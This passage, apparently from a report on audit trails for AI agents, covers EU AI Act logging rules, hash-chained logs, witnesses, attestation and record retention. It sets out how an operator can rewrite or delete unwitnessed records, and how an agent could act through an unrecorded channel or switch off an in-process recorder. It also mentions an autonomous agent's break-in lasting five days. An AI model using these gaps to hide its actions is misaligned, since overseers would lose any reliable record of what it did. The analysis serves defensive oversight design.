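| Systems already on the market before the relevant date | Only after a significant change in design |
| High-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest, even without such a change |

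A company that sells a hiring system in November 2027 could therefore omit these logs as long as its design stays much the same, unless the system is intended for public authorities.

An agent that writes statistical programs for a drug trial or checks a company's accounts would not normally be high-risk under the EU AI Act, because neither use is on the Act's lists. Even for high-risk systems, Article 12 leaves open whether the log must include the code that an agent ran, and it doesn't require the log to be protected against later edits. A company could probably comply with a log that lacks the detail needed to reproduce a result.

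### A three-record hash chain

A hash chain can reveal changes to a log. Halo-record is an open-source package that records an agent's tool calls, model calls and data access in this way. Each record contains the hash of the one before it, and the package calculates the record's own hash from all of its other contents:

h₁ = H(0, r₁), h₂ = H(h₁, r₂), h₃ = H(h₂, r₃).

Here r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the contents of the records, and H is SHA-256, a standard hash function. The first record has no predecessor, so it uses a row of zeros in place of a previous hash. The table shows a short chain with invented hashes, cut to four characters.

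| Record | Event | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent opens the patient data | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | The agent's program excludes 12 patients | 7c1e | b40a |
| 3 | The agent writes the results table | b40a | 93d5 |

If someone changes "12 patients" to "2 patients", the hash of record 2 is no longer b40a, so a simple program can detect the edit. The editor could replace b40a with the new hash, but record 3 would still contain the old one.

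The editor could also recalculate both hashes, which would make the chain consistent again with a new final hash, such as 51b7. Only someone who had saved 93d5 could tell that anything had changed. Halo's documentation therefore overstates the protection when it says that a chain proves its records are unedited even if the operator holds the only copy. Readers pointed this out to the package's author, Brian Kuan, under his *Show HN* post, and he agreed that the protection comes from publishing hashes regularly.

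Deleting the last record is even easier, because records 1 and 2 still form a valid chain. An outsider can detect the deletion only by knowing that there were three records or that the last hash was 93d5. An outsider who last saved a hash after record 2 would see nothing wrong. The operator can therefore remove or rewrite any record added after the last saved hash without being detected.

| What happened | The chain alone | With the latest hash held by an outsider |
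|---|---|---|
| Someone edits record 2 | Exposed | Exposed |
| Someone edits record 2 and recalculates the hashes | Not exposed | Exposed |
| Someone deletes record 3 | Not exposed | Exposed |
| The recorder never records an event | Not exposed | Not exposed |

If the agent emails the patient data by a route that the recorder doesn't cover, the chain will have no record of the email, but its hashes and record count will still be correct. As with steps missing from a provenance graph, an overseer can find the email only in another system's records, such as the mail server's log. Halo-record also runs in the same process as the agent, so an agent that can change its own software might be able to switch the recorder off.

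The outsider, which Halo calls a witness, could be a customer or an auditor. It stores only a record count and a hash, so it never sees the patient data. *Halo-record* (Zorz, 2026) reports that most early users are engineers and security researchers trying the package out. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a proposed standard for similar logs, adds optional digital signatures. A signature prevents anyone without the signing key from forging records, but the operator who holds the key can still rewrite them.

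A hash also can't restore a lost record. Zorz quotes Kuan on a break-in at the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, in which an autonomous agent took about 17,600 actions over five days. The company could retrieve only some of the agent's logs. A witness could have shown how many records were missing, but to read the missing records, investigators would have needed a copy of the log on another machine.

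### Attestation and proofs of execution

Hash chains protect a record after someone has written it, but the record may have been false from the start. With hardware attestation, a processor signs a hash of the software loaded into a protected area of the machine. A regulator can then confirm that a particular program ran there, as long as the chip is secure and its maker protects the signing keys. Running in the protected area often slows a program by less than ten per cent, although the slowdown depends on the program and the hardware.

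A cryptographic proof of execution certifies that a given program, run on given inputs, produced a given output, and it doesn't require trust in the chip. Checking the proof takes much less time than a long run would, and some versions keep the inputs secret. Producing the proof typically takes thousands of times as much computing as the run itself, and often far more. At a thousand times the computing, the proof for a ten-second program would take almost three hours.

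That might be acceptable for a trial's main result, but a regulator who has the data and the program can rerun it in ten seconds. Proofs are more useful when the data must stay private or the original run was very long. Neither method shows that the program follows the specification. If Claude's program assigns a score to the wrong visit, attestation and a cryptographic proof will both confirm that the program ran as written.

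### How long to keep the records

Keeping records for six months is too short for many disputes. Doubts about a drug or a set of accounts can arise years after approval, and by then the model's provider may have withdrawn the version that did the work. An auditor may then have only the saved data, programs and outputs to examine.

Storage space rarely prevents companies from keeping audit records. Claude's programs for the Alzheimer's trial came to about 850 lines and produced datasets with 51,294 records, all of which fit easily on a memory stick. Large simulations and solver certificates can take up terabytes, so companies may have to keep the inputs, code and settings and discard files they can regenerate. They should first confirm that a rerun gives the same result.

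Privacy is the harder problem, because logging patient data creates another copy that someone could steal, and patients may have a legal right to have their data deleted. Halo-record therefore stores hashes and edited summaries instead of raw inputs. An auditor can check a hash against the original file if the company still has it, but once the file is deleted, the auditor can't recover it from the hash or rerun the analysis.

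Hashing doesn't always hide personal data either. A century contains only about 36,500 possible birth dates, so anyone with the hash of a birth date can hash them all and find the match almost instantly. Adding a long secret random number to each date before hashing prevents this. Halo-record removes personal details automatically by looking for common patterns, as Zorz explains, so it could miss a doctor's description of a patient if the description contains no name or number.

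A company can keep the personal data in a separate, restricted store and put only the protected hashes in the chain. It can then delete a patient's data and the secret number without breaking the chain. The log will still show that the analysis used a record, but nobody can recover what the record contained. Deleting a patient's data can make a drug trial's published result impossible to reproduce, so the company has to decide in advance which data it must keep for the regulator.
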